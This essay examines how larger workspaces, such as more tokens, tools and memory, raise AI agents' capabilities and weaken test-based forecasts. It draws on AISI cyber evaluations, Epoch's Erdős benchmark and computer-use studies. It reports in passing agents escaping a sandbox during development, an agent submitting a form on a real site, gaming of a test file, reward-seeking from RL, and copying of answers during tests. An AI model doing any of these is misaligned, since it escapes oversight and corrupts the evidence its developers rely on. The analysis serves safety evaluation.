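In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern humans are biologically much like their distant ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate because they have better tools and knowledge. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) recalls defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains.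 An acquaintance asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world. Much of what a president can achieve comes from the office, and much of what an AI agent can achieve may similarly come from the access it has, such as an administrator's password.

Power in this sense comes from both capability and access. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a chain from capability to power to loss of control. They accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, so they want to prevent capable systems from gaining too much power. One of their methods is "least privilege", the security principle of giving each program only the access its task requires. They argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't overcome them just by improving its own design.

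A sandbox sets limits of this kind, but a more capable agent may be better at finding ways past them. Sharkey and colleagues suspect, for a similar reason, that capability and access will become correlated in highly capable systems, which are more attractive to thieves and better able to copy themselves elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also treats the capabilities that could lead to a loss of control separately from the environment that would enable it. This separation is sensible as long as nobody assumes that the two vary independently.

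### Hidden, new, or merely misplaced

A capability is unexpected if the developer's earlier tests and forecasts did not indicate it. A capability that surprises the public is not unexpected in this sense if the developer predicted it. People also use the phrase for quite different situations.

The capability may already have been present without anyone eliciting it. The *International AI Safety Report* warns that it is particularly hard to be sure a capability is absent, because a system's performance depends on how people prompt it and what software they put around it. Developers look for hidden capabilities with better prompts, better tools, larger budgets and light training. Sharkey and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning, a relatively short period of extra training, can give an approximate upper limit on what prompts alone could elicit.

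A system may also have acquired the capability recently, usually through training but sometimes just by reading. A model that can't attack computers may learn to do so from a manual for attack software in its prompt, and an agent with internet access might find such a manual by itself. Hidden and new capabilities can be hard to tell apart. Sharkey and colleagues mention a training method that drastically improved a model's performance on some tasks using 0.1 to 1 percent as much computation as its original training. It is unclear how much the method taught the model and how much the model could nearly do already.

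In other cases, people already knew about the capability and were surprised by where the system used it. For example, Claude submitted a form on a real website during Anthropic's tests, when it was already known that Claude could fill in forms. This is an unexpected use rather than an unexpected capability, and it needs a different remedy. Narrower access would have helped, as would a model less inclined to submit the form. Anthropic would have learned little from more thorough capability tests.

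### Fixed and changing weights

A model's parameters, or weights, normally stay fixed while people use it. A larger workspace then changes what the model can do in that workspace, and most of the gain disappears if the developer removes the extra resources.

Some of it can remain, because an agent may leave notes, programs or passwords that a later run picks up. Many developers now encourage this. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, describe memory stores that keep records of past work, written procedures called "skills", and standard formats for contacting tools and other agents. They write that many of the largest gains in reliability come from changes around the model rather than in it. They borrow an idea from the cognitive scientist Donald Norman, who pointed out that a shopping list replaces the task of remembering what to buy with the easier task of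 recognising it on a page, without improving anybody's memory.

A system can change a good deal while its weights stay the same. Sharkey and colleagues count prompts and searchable databases as parts of the system, and say that changing the prompt changes even its absolute capabilities. Their distinction is harder to apply to tools, because connecting a tool increases access but adding instructions for it changes the system itself, and developers typically do both at once.

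Reinforcement learning has more lasting effects because it changes the model's weights. A model carries the skills and habits it picks up in a large training workspace into every later workspace, including those without the tool that first made those skills and habits useful. A trick like the Amazon agent's with the test-configuration file, which spoils one result in ordinary use, can earn a reward in training and become a habit.

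Apollo Research reports in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) that the RL that companies use on their production models increases reward-seeking, a model's tendency to do whatever it believes its grader rewards. This result is about RL, not workspace size, but if it holds generally, a larger training workspace may add to the problem by offering more ways to satisfy the grader without doing the task.

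"Offline" can mean two things here. For Sharkey and colleagues, offline training uses data collected beforehand, while in online training a model learns from the results of its own actions. They consider online training potentially riskier because it resembles deployment. OpenAI's "offline world" has stored web pages instead of live internet, but RL inside it is still online training in their sense, so the model can still learn bad habits there.

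To find out whether a capability was hidden or new, a developer can keep the old version of a model and test both versions in both workspaces. These success rates are invented:

| | Small workspace | Large workspace |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL in the large workspace | 10% | 30% |
| After RL in the large workspace | 15% | 60% |

The old model rose from 10 to 30 percent in the large workspace without any further training, so it already had that part of the capability. Training adds only 5 points in the small workspace. If the two effects added up, the new model would reach 35 percent in the large workspace, but it reaches 60. The other 25 points come from combining training with the larger workspace, presumably because the model learned to use the extra resources. A developer who tested the new model only in the small workspace would see 15 percent and conclude that training had little effect.

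### Some hard cases

Suppose a model knows how to use a statistics program, but its sandbox doesn't have it. Philosophers separate general abilities from specific ones, and *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024) illustrates the difference with a baseball player. "Jian can hit a home run" is a general claim, while "Jian can hit a home run on the next pitch" is specific, and it is false if Jian has no bat. Similarly, the model has the general ability to use the program but can't use it in this sandbox. If the developer later installs the program and the model uses it well, the system can do something new although the model is the same. Whether this is unexpected depends on whether the developer had tested the model with such a program or predicted the result.

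If an agent writes a missing program itself, such as a calculator, Sharkey and colleagues would presumably call this a reachable capability. But an agent with a command line can write a great many tools, so the line between what it can do now and what it can reach depends largely on its time and tokens. The question is simpler when the workspace is stated, because the agent had the capability from the start if its budget was large enough to write the program and then use it. An agent can't, however, grant itself permission to use a closed network. It has to exploit a flaw or use someone else's key, and the developer then learns something about its propensities as well as its capabilities.

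When a thousand copies of a model share notes, their weights stay the same and no single copy becomes more skilled. Barack and Jaegle (2022) argue in *Extended Intelligence* that the disposition to perform tasks successfully belongs to an agent together with its context, which can include tools and other agents. On that view, the thousand copies form a different system from one copy, and tests of one copy may reveal little about the group.

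A simple calculation shows how large the difference can be. Imagine a task with two steps, where a copy gets one try at each step and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving it. A copy working alone completes the task one time in a million. Among a thousand copies that can't communicate, the chance that at least one completes it is about 1 in 1,000. If they share notes, one copy's solution to the first step allows all thousand to try the second. The chance that somebody solves a given step is

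1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

so the group completes both steps about 40 percent of the time. This assumes that the copies recognise a correct solution and fail independently of one another. Copies of one model may well make the same mistakes, which would lower the figure. To measure what the notes contribute, a tester should compare the group with a thousand copies that have no notes, since a thousand attempts are better than one in any case.

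The last case is an answer key left in the files. An agent that copies from it gets a perfect score without showing the capability that the test was supposed to measure. The score shows only that the agent can find and read a file, which was already expected, and that the developer gave it access to the wrong one. The score is less clear as evidence of propensity. Copying counts little against the model if the key appeared in an ordinary listing of the folder and the instructions didn't mention it, but much more if the agent went looking for the key after being told not to. Running the test again without the key settles whether the agent has the capability, but not what the copying implied about its propensities.

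### The argument for concern

The worry about larger workspaces rests on three premises:

1. A larger workspace raises what a system can do.
2. Tests in a smaller workspace cannot foretell the rise.
3. The system may use the gain outside its task.

If all three are true, enlarging a workspace raises the risk that a system does something outside its task that its developer didn't foresee.

A larger workspace that gives an agent more access expands what it can do almost by definition, since an agent with a network connection can do things on a network. Only experiments can show how much capability extra time, tokens and processors add. If they added nothing, test results from a small workspace would also be accurate for a large one. An agent that runs for ten hours would still have more chances to do harm than one that runs for an hour, but only through capabilities the developer already knew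 about.

Suppose instead that the gains are real but developers can use tests to predict them. The system might be just as dangerous, but the developer would know roughly what to guard against and could strengthen the barriers before enlarging the workspace, or leave the workspace as it was. The forecast could be inexact, but it would have to cover the right skills, since an accurate forecast of an average score can miss a new skill that affects only a few tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor think technical progress is more predictable than its social effects, and they credit Daniel Kokotajlo, who disagrees with them about most of this, with remarkably accurate technical predictions in 2021. But those predictions concerned the whole field over several years, so they are weak evidence that anyone can predict what one model will do with one new tool.

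If the system never used its gains outside its task, the surprises would be things like a better bug fix. People could still misuse a capability that the developer had missed, but that is a separate problem with different remedies, such as vetting customers. The third premise also needs an estimated rate in place of "may", because the size of the risk depends on how often the system misbehaves and how many times it runs.

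The argument also depends on barriers and monitoring not improving enough to make up for the larger workspace. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably object, since they believe developers can control AI systems without alignment, that is, without first making sure the systems' aims match people's. They write that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo and others dispute that control alone is enough.

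The July break-in counts somewhat against Narayanan and Kapoor. OpenAI had good reason to keep its agents inside, and they got out anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor also hold that AI's risks arise in deployment rather than development, but the break-in happened during development. Sharkey and colleagues had argued in 2023 that the line between training and deployment matters only because it roughly tracks a system's access, and that a system in training can have dangerous access too. Still, OpenAI cut back its standing privileges only after the break-in, so the break-in was not a fair test of least privilege. A better test would be whether the repaired barriers hold against models more capable than the ones that got out.

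## What more time and more tokens change

Time and tokens are the simplest parts of a workspace to enlarge. A developer can double an agent's token budget without changing the model's weights or adding any tool, file or connection. If the agent then regularly succeeds at something it used to fail at, the larger budget is very likely the reason. Experiments on budgets are therefore a fairly clean test of whether a larger workspace makes a system more capable.

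An agent uses both time and tokens while its model reads and writes, but only time while it waits for a program to finish. A run ends when it reaches its time limit or its token limit, whichever comes first, so raising only the other limit doesn't extend the run.

### How a larger budget helps a fixed model

A model computes each new token from the text before it, so when it works through a problem in writing, it can use the results of earlier steps in later ones, much as a person does with long multiplication on paper. A model limited to very few tokens has to answer before it has finished these steps.

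A larger budget also allows more attempts. The harness can restart the model from scratch several times, or the model can continue after a wrong answer and try another approach in the same run.

Using tokens to check and correct work can help more than using them to start again. Suppose a task has 50 steps, the model gets each step right 98 percent of the time, and one mistake ruins the result. The model then completes the task with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 percent. If it also checks each step, notices every mistake and retries the failed step once, a step goes wrong only when both tries fail. The probability of that is 0.02² = 0.0004, so the model completes the task about 98 percent of the time. Besides the checks, this adds one step on average. Without checking, the model would need nine complete runs to have the same chance of at least one success. Real checks miss some mistakes,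 and a model that has misunderstood a step may get it wrong twice, so the actual benefit is smaller.

Once a run outgrows the model's context window, the model can no longer use anything the harness's summary leaves out.

### The chance of at least one success

Suppose a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, so that it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, it fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. Therefore

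chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has a 2 percent chance of success on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 percent. In 200 attempts, it is about 98 percent. A tester who makes ten attempts has about an 18 percent chance of seeing a success, and will probably conclude, wrongly, that the model can't do the task.

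The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but a model may repeat the same mistakes across attempts, as in the earlier example of the thousand copies. Developers usually add some randomness to the choice of tokens, which makes the attempts differ but doesn't supply a fact the model lacks.

A person or program must also be able to recognise a correct answer. At a 2 percent success rate, 200 attempts produce about 4 correct answers and 196 wrong ones, which are of little use if nobody can tell them apart. Software tests and proof checkers can do this with little effort for some tasks. But a poor checker's errors also accumulate over repeated attempts. If it accepts 1 percent of wrong answers, it has about a 40 percent chance of accepting at least one of 50.

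And if p is zero, the formula gives zero for any number of attempts.

An average success rate can include many problems that AI systems have no chance of solving. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem while a new database reveals most* reported in January 2026 that AI systems had solved 1 to 2 percent of the problems that people tried them on, from a large collection left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. These successes clustered on the easier problems. At a 2 percent success rate, the formula predicts that 50 attempts at each problem would solve 64 percent of the collection, but only if every problem has the same 2 percent chance. If half the problems had a 4 percent chance and the other half had none, the average would still be 2 percent, but 50 attempts would solve only about 43 percent of them. If 2 percent of the problems were certain successes and the rest were impossible,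 the 49 attempts after the first would solve no additional problems.

### Larger budgets on seven benchmarks

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured the effects of larger token budgets. They, most of them at AISI, ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks, with caps of 5 to 30 million tokens per run. They added earlier AISI results from two cyberattack tests with caps of 50 and 100 million tokens, which brought the number of models to twelve.

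In the main experiment, each model made five runs at each task under each of two conditions, with up to 999 answers per run. In one condition the harness reported whether each answer was correct, and in the other it confirmed only that the answer had been saved. A separate model ended the run if three answers in a row meant the same thing. When the model's context passed 130,000 tokens, the harness replaced the older part with a summary.

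McFadyen and colleagues compared results at their caps with results at the limits other testers usually set, using the highest limit where those varied. Their caps were 1.4 to 625 times the usual limits, so the last column below, which is calculated from their figures, divides each gain by log₁₀(cap ÷ usual limit).

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual limit (tokens) | Cap (tokens) | Average gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
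|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many subjects | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | Jobs on a command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | Difficult medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | 0.1 |

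Terminal-Bench looks almost unaffected by budget in the fifth column because its budget increase was small. Its gain per tenfold increase is close to FrontierMath's, and all six models were still improving at the cap. The benchmark limits time, from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours with a median of 15 minutes, and the 7.3 million tokens correspond to the longest limit. A tester who allows 15 minutes stops much earlier on the curve. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports a gain of about 25 percent on the two software benchmarks between 1 million and 10 million tokens.

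On HealthBench, by contrast, all six models had stopped improving before 16,000 tokens, so a budget 625 times as large improved their scores by practically nothing. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that the questions may depend on knowledge that more searching doesn't supply, but they also mention faulty grading or an unsuitable harness as possible explanations.

The FrontierMath result is less reliable than it looks because it comes from twelve tasks, the gains varied widely between models, and newer models may have seen some of these public problems in training.

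Part of the gain on Humanity's Last Exam came from feedback, since the model gained 15.5 points when it was told whether its answers were right and 8.3 when it was not. The researchers removed the multiple-choice questions because a model allowed to keep answering until it was right could try every option. Outside a test, a programmer can get similar feedback by running the code, but a person asking a hard philosophy question has none to give.

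Even the condition without feedback was scored generously, because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct, including one the model later replaced with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell furthest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse.

Token caps can also sound larger than they are, because the later millions of tokens allow far fewer actions than the first million. On SWE-Bench Pro, the researchers estimate that a run uses about 473,000 tokens in 50 turns and 16 million in 250. Five times as many turns take about 34 times as many tokens, presumably because the harness sends a longer history at each turn.

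### Skills that appear only at large budgets

An average can hide a task that goes from impossible to possible, and that change matters more than the average to a developer looking for unexpected capabilities. One of the cyberattack tests, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network. The agent must get into the network, steal passwords, move between machines and take data from a protected database. AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours. No model AISI tested completed the attack until it had at least 30 million tokens.

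Token limits affect long tasks most, and these can include the most dangerous ones. A budget that covers every one-hour task in a test may run out halfway through a twenty-hour one. The other test was a set of 71 short hacking exercises in which the agent has to find a hidden piece of text. All ten models AISI tried on it were still improving at 50 million tokens. The Decoder reports that AISI's models solved about 8 percent of cyber tasks only when given more than 10 million tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which describes joint work with Irregular, concludes that testers need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do on cyber tasks.

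Newer models generally made better use of a large budget. McFadyen and colleagues looked at the tasks each model solved in at least two of its five runs, to exclude lucky single successes. Later models solved more tasks by this standard on all six benchmarks analyzed. The analysis left out The Last Ones because it is a single task. Later models also solved those tasks more consistently on five of the six benchmarks, but needed significantly fewer tokens per solution on only four. A company that keeps the same small token cap from one model to the next may therefore miss much of the improvement.

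The token cap matters less once a model is very good at the tasks. AISI reports success rates near 100 percent for Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the longest of its short cyber tasks with only 2.5 million tokens, so a larger budget could hardly improve those scores.

### When a model runs out of tokens but gains little from more

A group of government institutes got a quite different result with two weaker, freely downloadable models, which *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) calls Model E and Model F. Each model made ten attempts at each of the 40 hacking tasks in Cybench and the 79 easier ones in Intercode, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The testers then repeated the experiment with up to 5 million tokens, but have no Cybench result for Model F at that limit.

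Doubling the token limit made almost no difference to Model E's success rate on Cybench, even though the model had used up its tokens in about 81 percent of its failed attempts. The testers also estimated the results for smaller budgets by counting only the successes that came early enough. For both models and both sets of tasks, the gains from more tokens had become small before 1 million tokens.

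Model E spent much of its budget repeating itself. In 55 percent of its attempts, the testers found consecutive passages of reasoning that were nearly identical. In 29 percent, it made the same tool call at least three times in a row. In one attempt it wrote that it was giving up, failed to end the run, and then wrote the same message again. Model F often stopped before using its full budget, so a larger budget would not have helped in those attempts. It abandoned about 40 percent of its failed attempts and reached the limit in only 19 percent of its failures on Cybench.

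A run that ends at its token limit may still have had enough tokens. A rise in success rates when the limit is raised is better evidence that the limit was too low.

The January exercise is compatible with the later AISI study. It tested two models of modest ability and doubled the budget once, while McFadyen and colleagues tested much stronger models over a far wider range. Their results also include cases like Model E. On The Last Ones, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving within 100 million tokens, apparently because the remaining steps were too hard for it. The two oldest models levelled off earlier than the newer ones on FrontierMath. Seah and colleagues warn that more capable models may need higher limits.

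Some of the failures had nothing to do with the model's ability. One Intercode task required a file from the internet, but the sandbox could not find the site, and all twenty attempts by the two models failed. Another task's instructions gave the wrong file name, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A strong enough agent might have worked around these faults, but it is easier for a developer to correct a file name than for an agent to spend a million tokens working it out.

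More attempts might help even where longer runs don't. On 49 percent of the Intercode tasks, Model E succeeded in some of its ten attempts and failed in others, and for Model F the figure was 57 percent. A single attempt at such a task can easily misrepresent what the model can do.

### Sixty-eight open problems

Most benchmarks use problems with known answers. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, published on 1 September 2026, introduced a test of 68 unsolved mathematical conjectures. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose the ones he considered most interesting and difficult.

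A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. This makes success unusually easy to recognise, because a false proof is very unlikely to pass. Using Lean also makes the work longer. An OpenAI model had earlier settled another Erdős problem with an 18-page proof, and the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines. An agent therefore uses some of its budget to write a proof in Lean after it has found the idea.

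Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. It worked offline, with mathematical software and a stored collection of 476,000 papers. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 conjectures, one for $218 in 15 hours and the other for $247 in 16 hours. Two other OpenAI models and two from Anthropic solved none. At roughly $15 an hour, Astra would spend its $300 in about 20 hours, well before the 72-hour limit.

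An accounting mistake in the same run nearly doubled Astra's budget, which raised the number of conjectures it solved from two to three. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, explains that OpenAI had not published Astra's prices, so the harness used those of an older model, which were about half as high. Astra's failed attempts therefore cost between $545 and $572. The third solution cost $405, and Adamczewski and Bloom left it out of the score. The comparison isn't perfect, because Astra could see the mistaken spending figure and paced its work by it. An agent that knew its real limit might have worked faster.

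Epoch AI also made less systematic attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets and different versions of the harness. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the conjectures at least once.

| Conjecture | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each solution | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | 27 and 84 hours |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | 5 to 19 hours |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | 8 to 17 hours |
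| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 | 20 hours |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 | 41 hours |

Astra disproved Conjecture 1, which Erdős made in 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős proposed that the largest of n such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ.

The results don't support a single success rate for all 68 conjectures. If each had a 3 percent chance of being solved on every attempt, three attempts at each would solve about six, close to the actual five, but almost all of those would be solved only once, and it would be practically impossible for one to be solved six times out of six. For Astra, two of the conjectures were evidently easy, three were possible with luck or money, and most of the others were much harder. Epoch AI completed 172 attempts at 56 of the unsolved conjectures, and none succeeded. If their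 average chance of being solved had been above about 1.7 percent per attempt, the probability of no successes would have been less than one in twenty. However, each had only two to five attempts, so Astra may still be able to solve a few of them.

For conjectures 1, 548 and 571, every solution cost more than $300. More attempts at the original limit might never have solved them, but it is hard to be sure because Epoch AI changed the harness as well as the budget. Separate attempts at the same conjecture sometimes produced the same argument. On a first look, Bloom and Adamczewski judged the two disproofs of conjecture 1 to be essentially the same, while the six disproofs of conjecture 74 contained three different arguments.

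Epoch AI estimates that all the attempts cost over $220,000, or more than $44,000 per conjecture solved, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run, which produced two solutions. The $20,000 figure appears to assume that each failed attempt cost the intended $300. Based on what Astra actually spent, the run would have cost closer to $37,000.

Astra solved five of the 68 problems, but by 29 October 2026 people or AI systems had settled 17, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), many of them in a release of over 700 proofs by OpenAI that month. Since the list includes solutions by anyone, using any method, we can't use it to estimate how many more Astra would have solved with a larger budget.

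### One long run or several short ones

The same number of tokens can be used for one long run or several shorter ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two by dividing each benchmark's full token cap among ten separate runs and counting a task as solved if any run succeeded.

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten runs sharing the same budget |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50% | 78% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 42% | 61% |
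| Terminal-Bench | 66% | 72% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67% | 70% |
| FrontierMath | 63% | 65% |

(For HealthBench, which gives partial marks, "solved" here means a score above the overall median.)

Ten runs did much better than one on the two question-and-answer benchmarks, where attempts are short and starting over wastes little work. The other three benchmarks require long work in the sandbox, and there ten runs overtook a single run only when the total budget was close to the cap. With smaller budgets, each run stopped too soon to make progress. Splitting FrontierMath's usual limit of 1 million tokens among ten runs would leave each with 100,000, too few to work well on advanced mathematics.

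The newest models gained least from being restarted. On FrontierMath, three of the six did worse with ten short runs than with one long run. This fits the earlier calculation with 50 steps, in which correcting mistakes along the way took far less work than starting over, but only for a model that can detect its mistakes.

More tokens in a single run often didn't help because the models ran out of new answers well before they ran out of tokens. When models received no feedback, the rule against repeated answers ended 92 to 100 percent of runs on FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench. On Terminal-Bench, however, about a third of such runs reached the token cap. Learning whether an answer was correct helped the models there decide when to try a different approach. With that feedback, they achieved 90 percent of their gain from resubmitting within 5 submissions, compared with 14 when they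 had to judge for themselves.

A developer can find out whether an agent failed because its budget was too small by recording why each run ended and repeating some of the failed runs with a much larger budget. If the agent was still making progress when its tokens ran out, the low score may understate what it can do. If it was repeating itself, a fresh start, better feedback or a different tool is likely to help more than another million tokens.

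## What tools, storage and computing power change

A different tool can help where more tokens don't, because it changes how the agent does the work. A model that multiplies two long numbers in writing can make a mistake at any step, while a short program multiplies them exactly. Files let an agent look up a passage when it needs one instead of holding a whole document in its context window, and extra memory lets it run programs that would otherwise crash.

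These effects are harder to measure than the effect of a token budget. Commercial agents usually come with tools, instructions and other software, so a good score doesn't show which part helped. A cleaner experiment would keep the model fixed and add only a plain computer.

### The same models with and without a computer

*Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models from 2025 on the same questions under two conditions. In one, the model wrote its answer directly. In the other, it worked as an agent in a container with Linux, Python and a few scientific libraries. It had a command line, a file editor and a command for ending the task, and could take up to 100 turns.

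The questions covered six fields other than programming: competition mathematics, undergraduate physics, chemistry, medicine, long documents, and writing tasks with strict formal rules. An agent's whole session was limited to about 65,000 tokens (twice that for long documents), roughly the same as the limit on a single response without the computer, so agents with the computer did not get a larger token budget.

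Each cell gives the percentage score without the computer, then with it. The numbers in the Qwen models' names are their parameter counts in billions.

| Model | Mathematics | Chemistry | Long documents | Physics | Biomedicine | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.6 → 92.2 | 83.3 → 84.4 | 60.5 → 61.8 | 46.7 → 52.5 | 37.0 → 38.0 | 59.3 → 72.0 |
| GPT-5 | 87.8 → 97.9 | 81.1 → 81.6 | 66.3 → 66.8 | 41.0 → 45.8 | 55.8 → 49.0 | 71.3 → 78.3 |
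| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 89.8 → 97.7 | 76.7 → 77.8 | 60.8 → 63.8 | 37.6 → 45.2 | 38.8 → 41.6 | 60.3 → 74.7 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 71.3 → 76.3 | 54.0 → 68.4 | 52.3 → 58.5 | 30.3 → 35.8 | 26.2 → 28.2 | 73.0 → 61.3 |
| Kimi K2 | 90.2 → 94.4 | 74.4 → 77.6 | 60.3 → 61.8 | 40.6 → 42.3 | 40.4 → 35.4 | 65.0 → 68.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 26.0 → 41.5 | 48.7 → 54.0 | 24.6 → 23.9 | 23.9 → 28.9 | 14.4 → 18.2 | 34.7 → 40.3 |
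| Qwen3-4B | 46.0 → 32.5 | 56.4 → 49.3 | 8.6 → 10.5 | 22.9 → 25.6 | 10.2 → 9.4 | 33.7 → 29.0 |

The six larger models improved in 32 of their 36 comparisons, and all six improved in mathematics and physics. Qwen3-Coder, a programming model, gained the most, with 15.5 points in mathematics. Presumably the computer let it apply its programming skill to problems that it was poor at solving in prose.

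Cheng and colleagues call the gains consistent, which slightly overstates the results. GPT-5 lost 6.8 points in biomedicine, and MiniMax-M2 lost 11.7 points at following instructions. Some of the gains are also tiny, such as GPT-5's half a point in chemistry, or about two more correct answers out of 450.

The instructions may explain some of the losses. The prompt, which varied slightly by field, required the agent to write and run code rather than just think about the answer, and forbade it to type an answer straight into the program. These rules suit a long calculation better than a question about a patient's symptoms, which offers little to calculate. Cheng and colleagues suggest instead that the models made too little use of the computer in biomedicine, where their sessions were shortest. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because it added the computer and the instructions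 together.

A model that can't use tools well may do better without them. Qwen3-4B did worse with them in four of the six fields and lost 13.5 points in mathematics. It took an average of 23.7 turns per task, compared with 12.6 for the other models, but accomplished less. For example, it ran calculations in about 3% of its turns, compared with 12.5% for the others.

### Outside resources, files and code

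Cheng and colleagues identify three ways in which the computer helped: the agents fetched things from outside, kept and searched files, and ran code.

In one chemistry task, a model had to predict the properties of molecules from their names alone. It first tried to install a chemistry package, but the installation failed because of a version conflict. By turn 8 it was installing Java, and on turn 12 it looked up the latest release of OPSIN, a free program that converts chemical names into molecular structures. It installed OPSIN on turn 14 and had the structures by turn 18. Neither Java nor OPSIN was in the sandbox at the start.

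The agent started with three tools but could use almost any free program it could find and install, so it had a very large set of what Sharkey and colleagues call reachable capabilities. The models relied on outside resources most in chemistry, where they did so in 18.4% of their turns.

Running code mattered most in mathematics, where the models made calculations in 43.4% of their turns, often to check a solution. It also helped with writing. One task called for three sentences about medieval history with the same number of characters and no words in common. The model wrote a program to check its draft, whose sentences had 90, 95 and 91 characters and used "the" twice. It then wrote another program that combined ready-made phrases and found 363 sets of sentences that met both conditions.

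Storing the documents as files mainly saved tokens. The document sets averaged about 100,000 tokens, and agents could search them for a key word and read only the lines around it. Qwen3-Coder's token use on these questions fell from about 103,000 to 13,000, and DeepSeek's from 90,000 to 25,000. Accuracy changed much less, falling 0.7 points for Qwen3-Coder and rising 3.0 points for DeepSeek.

When Claude had a computer, it scored 61.8% if it read the documents from files but only 11.9% if they were in its prompt. It scored 60.5% with the documents in its prompt and no computer, so it could evidently read long prompts. My best guess is that the 11.9% score was due to the session's token limit, most of which the documents used up before Claude had run any commands.

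On shorter tasks, models usually used more tokens with the computer than without it. In chemistry, DeepSeek used about six times as many and gained 1.1 points. Kimi K2 was an exception in mathematics, where it gained 4.2 points while using 42% fewer tokens.

A text-only model can't produce some kinds of output, so those results have no score to compare them with. An agent in the same sandbox wrote a program that drew 360 frames and joined them into a short birthday video. Others made an interactive map, a conference poster and a piano piece. Cheng and colleagues admit that the results were simple and fell short of professional work.

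An agent with files and an internet connection can also look up the answers to a test. Cheng and colleagues reworded their questions to make them harder to look up and checked a sample of sessions by hand. Cursor, which sells a coding tool, found that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix rather than worked it out in 63% of its successes on SWE-Bench Pro. When Cursor sealed the projects' change histories and restricted internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

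The drop for Opus 4.8 is much smaller than the share of copied fixes, so the model could apparently solve most of those problems without copying. Restricting internet access can remove documentation as well as answers, so some of the drop may have nothing to do with copying.

### Training with the computer and testing without it

Cheng and colleagues also used RL to train the two Qwen models in the sandbox. The training tasks were ordinary questions about encyclopedia articles, stories, exams and news, and did not overlap with the six tests. The background material was in files, sometimes mixed with irrelevant ones, so the model had to find it. The reward depended only on the final answer.

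Qwen3-4B's mathematics scores show how training and workspace can interact:

| | Without the computer | With the computer |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 46.0% | 32.5% |
| After RL in the sandbox | 51.0% | 53.3% |

Before training, the computer hindered the model, and a developer might reasonably have concluded that this model had no use for one. After training, the computer helped modestly, and the model needed 7.0 turns per task instead of 23.7.

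Some of the improvement remained when the researchers took the computer away. Averaged over the six fields, sandbox training raised Qwen3-4B's score by 10.0 points with the computer and 1.5 without it. Text-only RL on the same material raised the score by 2.4 points with the computer and slightly lowered it without one. After sandbox training, the model's text-only answers contained nearly twice as many phrases such as "let's verify". Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that it had learned to check its work, but such phrases are only weak evidence of checking.

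The carry-over was weaker for Qwen3-Coder. Without the computer, it gained about one point, roughly the same as from text-only RL, and it used self-checking phrases barely more often than before. Results from two fairly small models can't show how much of this would happen in a frontier model.

Having to look for the files during training seems to have helped Qwen3-4B in mathematics. It scored 53.3% with the computer, compared with 37.7% when the researchers trained it with the same material in the prompt instead. In biomedicine, the version trained with the material in its prompt did better.

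### Memory and processors

The agents in that study each needed only about 200 MB of memory at their busiest. Coding agents often need much more, and *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (Anthropic, 2026) describes what happens when they can't get it. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench, the set of command-line jobs, with the same Claude model and harness under six memory and processor settings. The strictest setting gave each task exactly the amount the benchmark recommends and killed the container if it went over, while the loosest had no limit.

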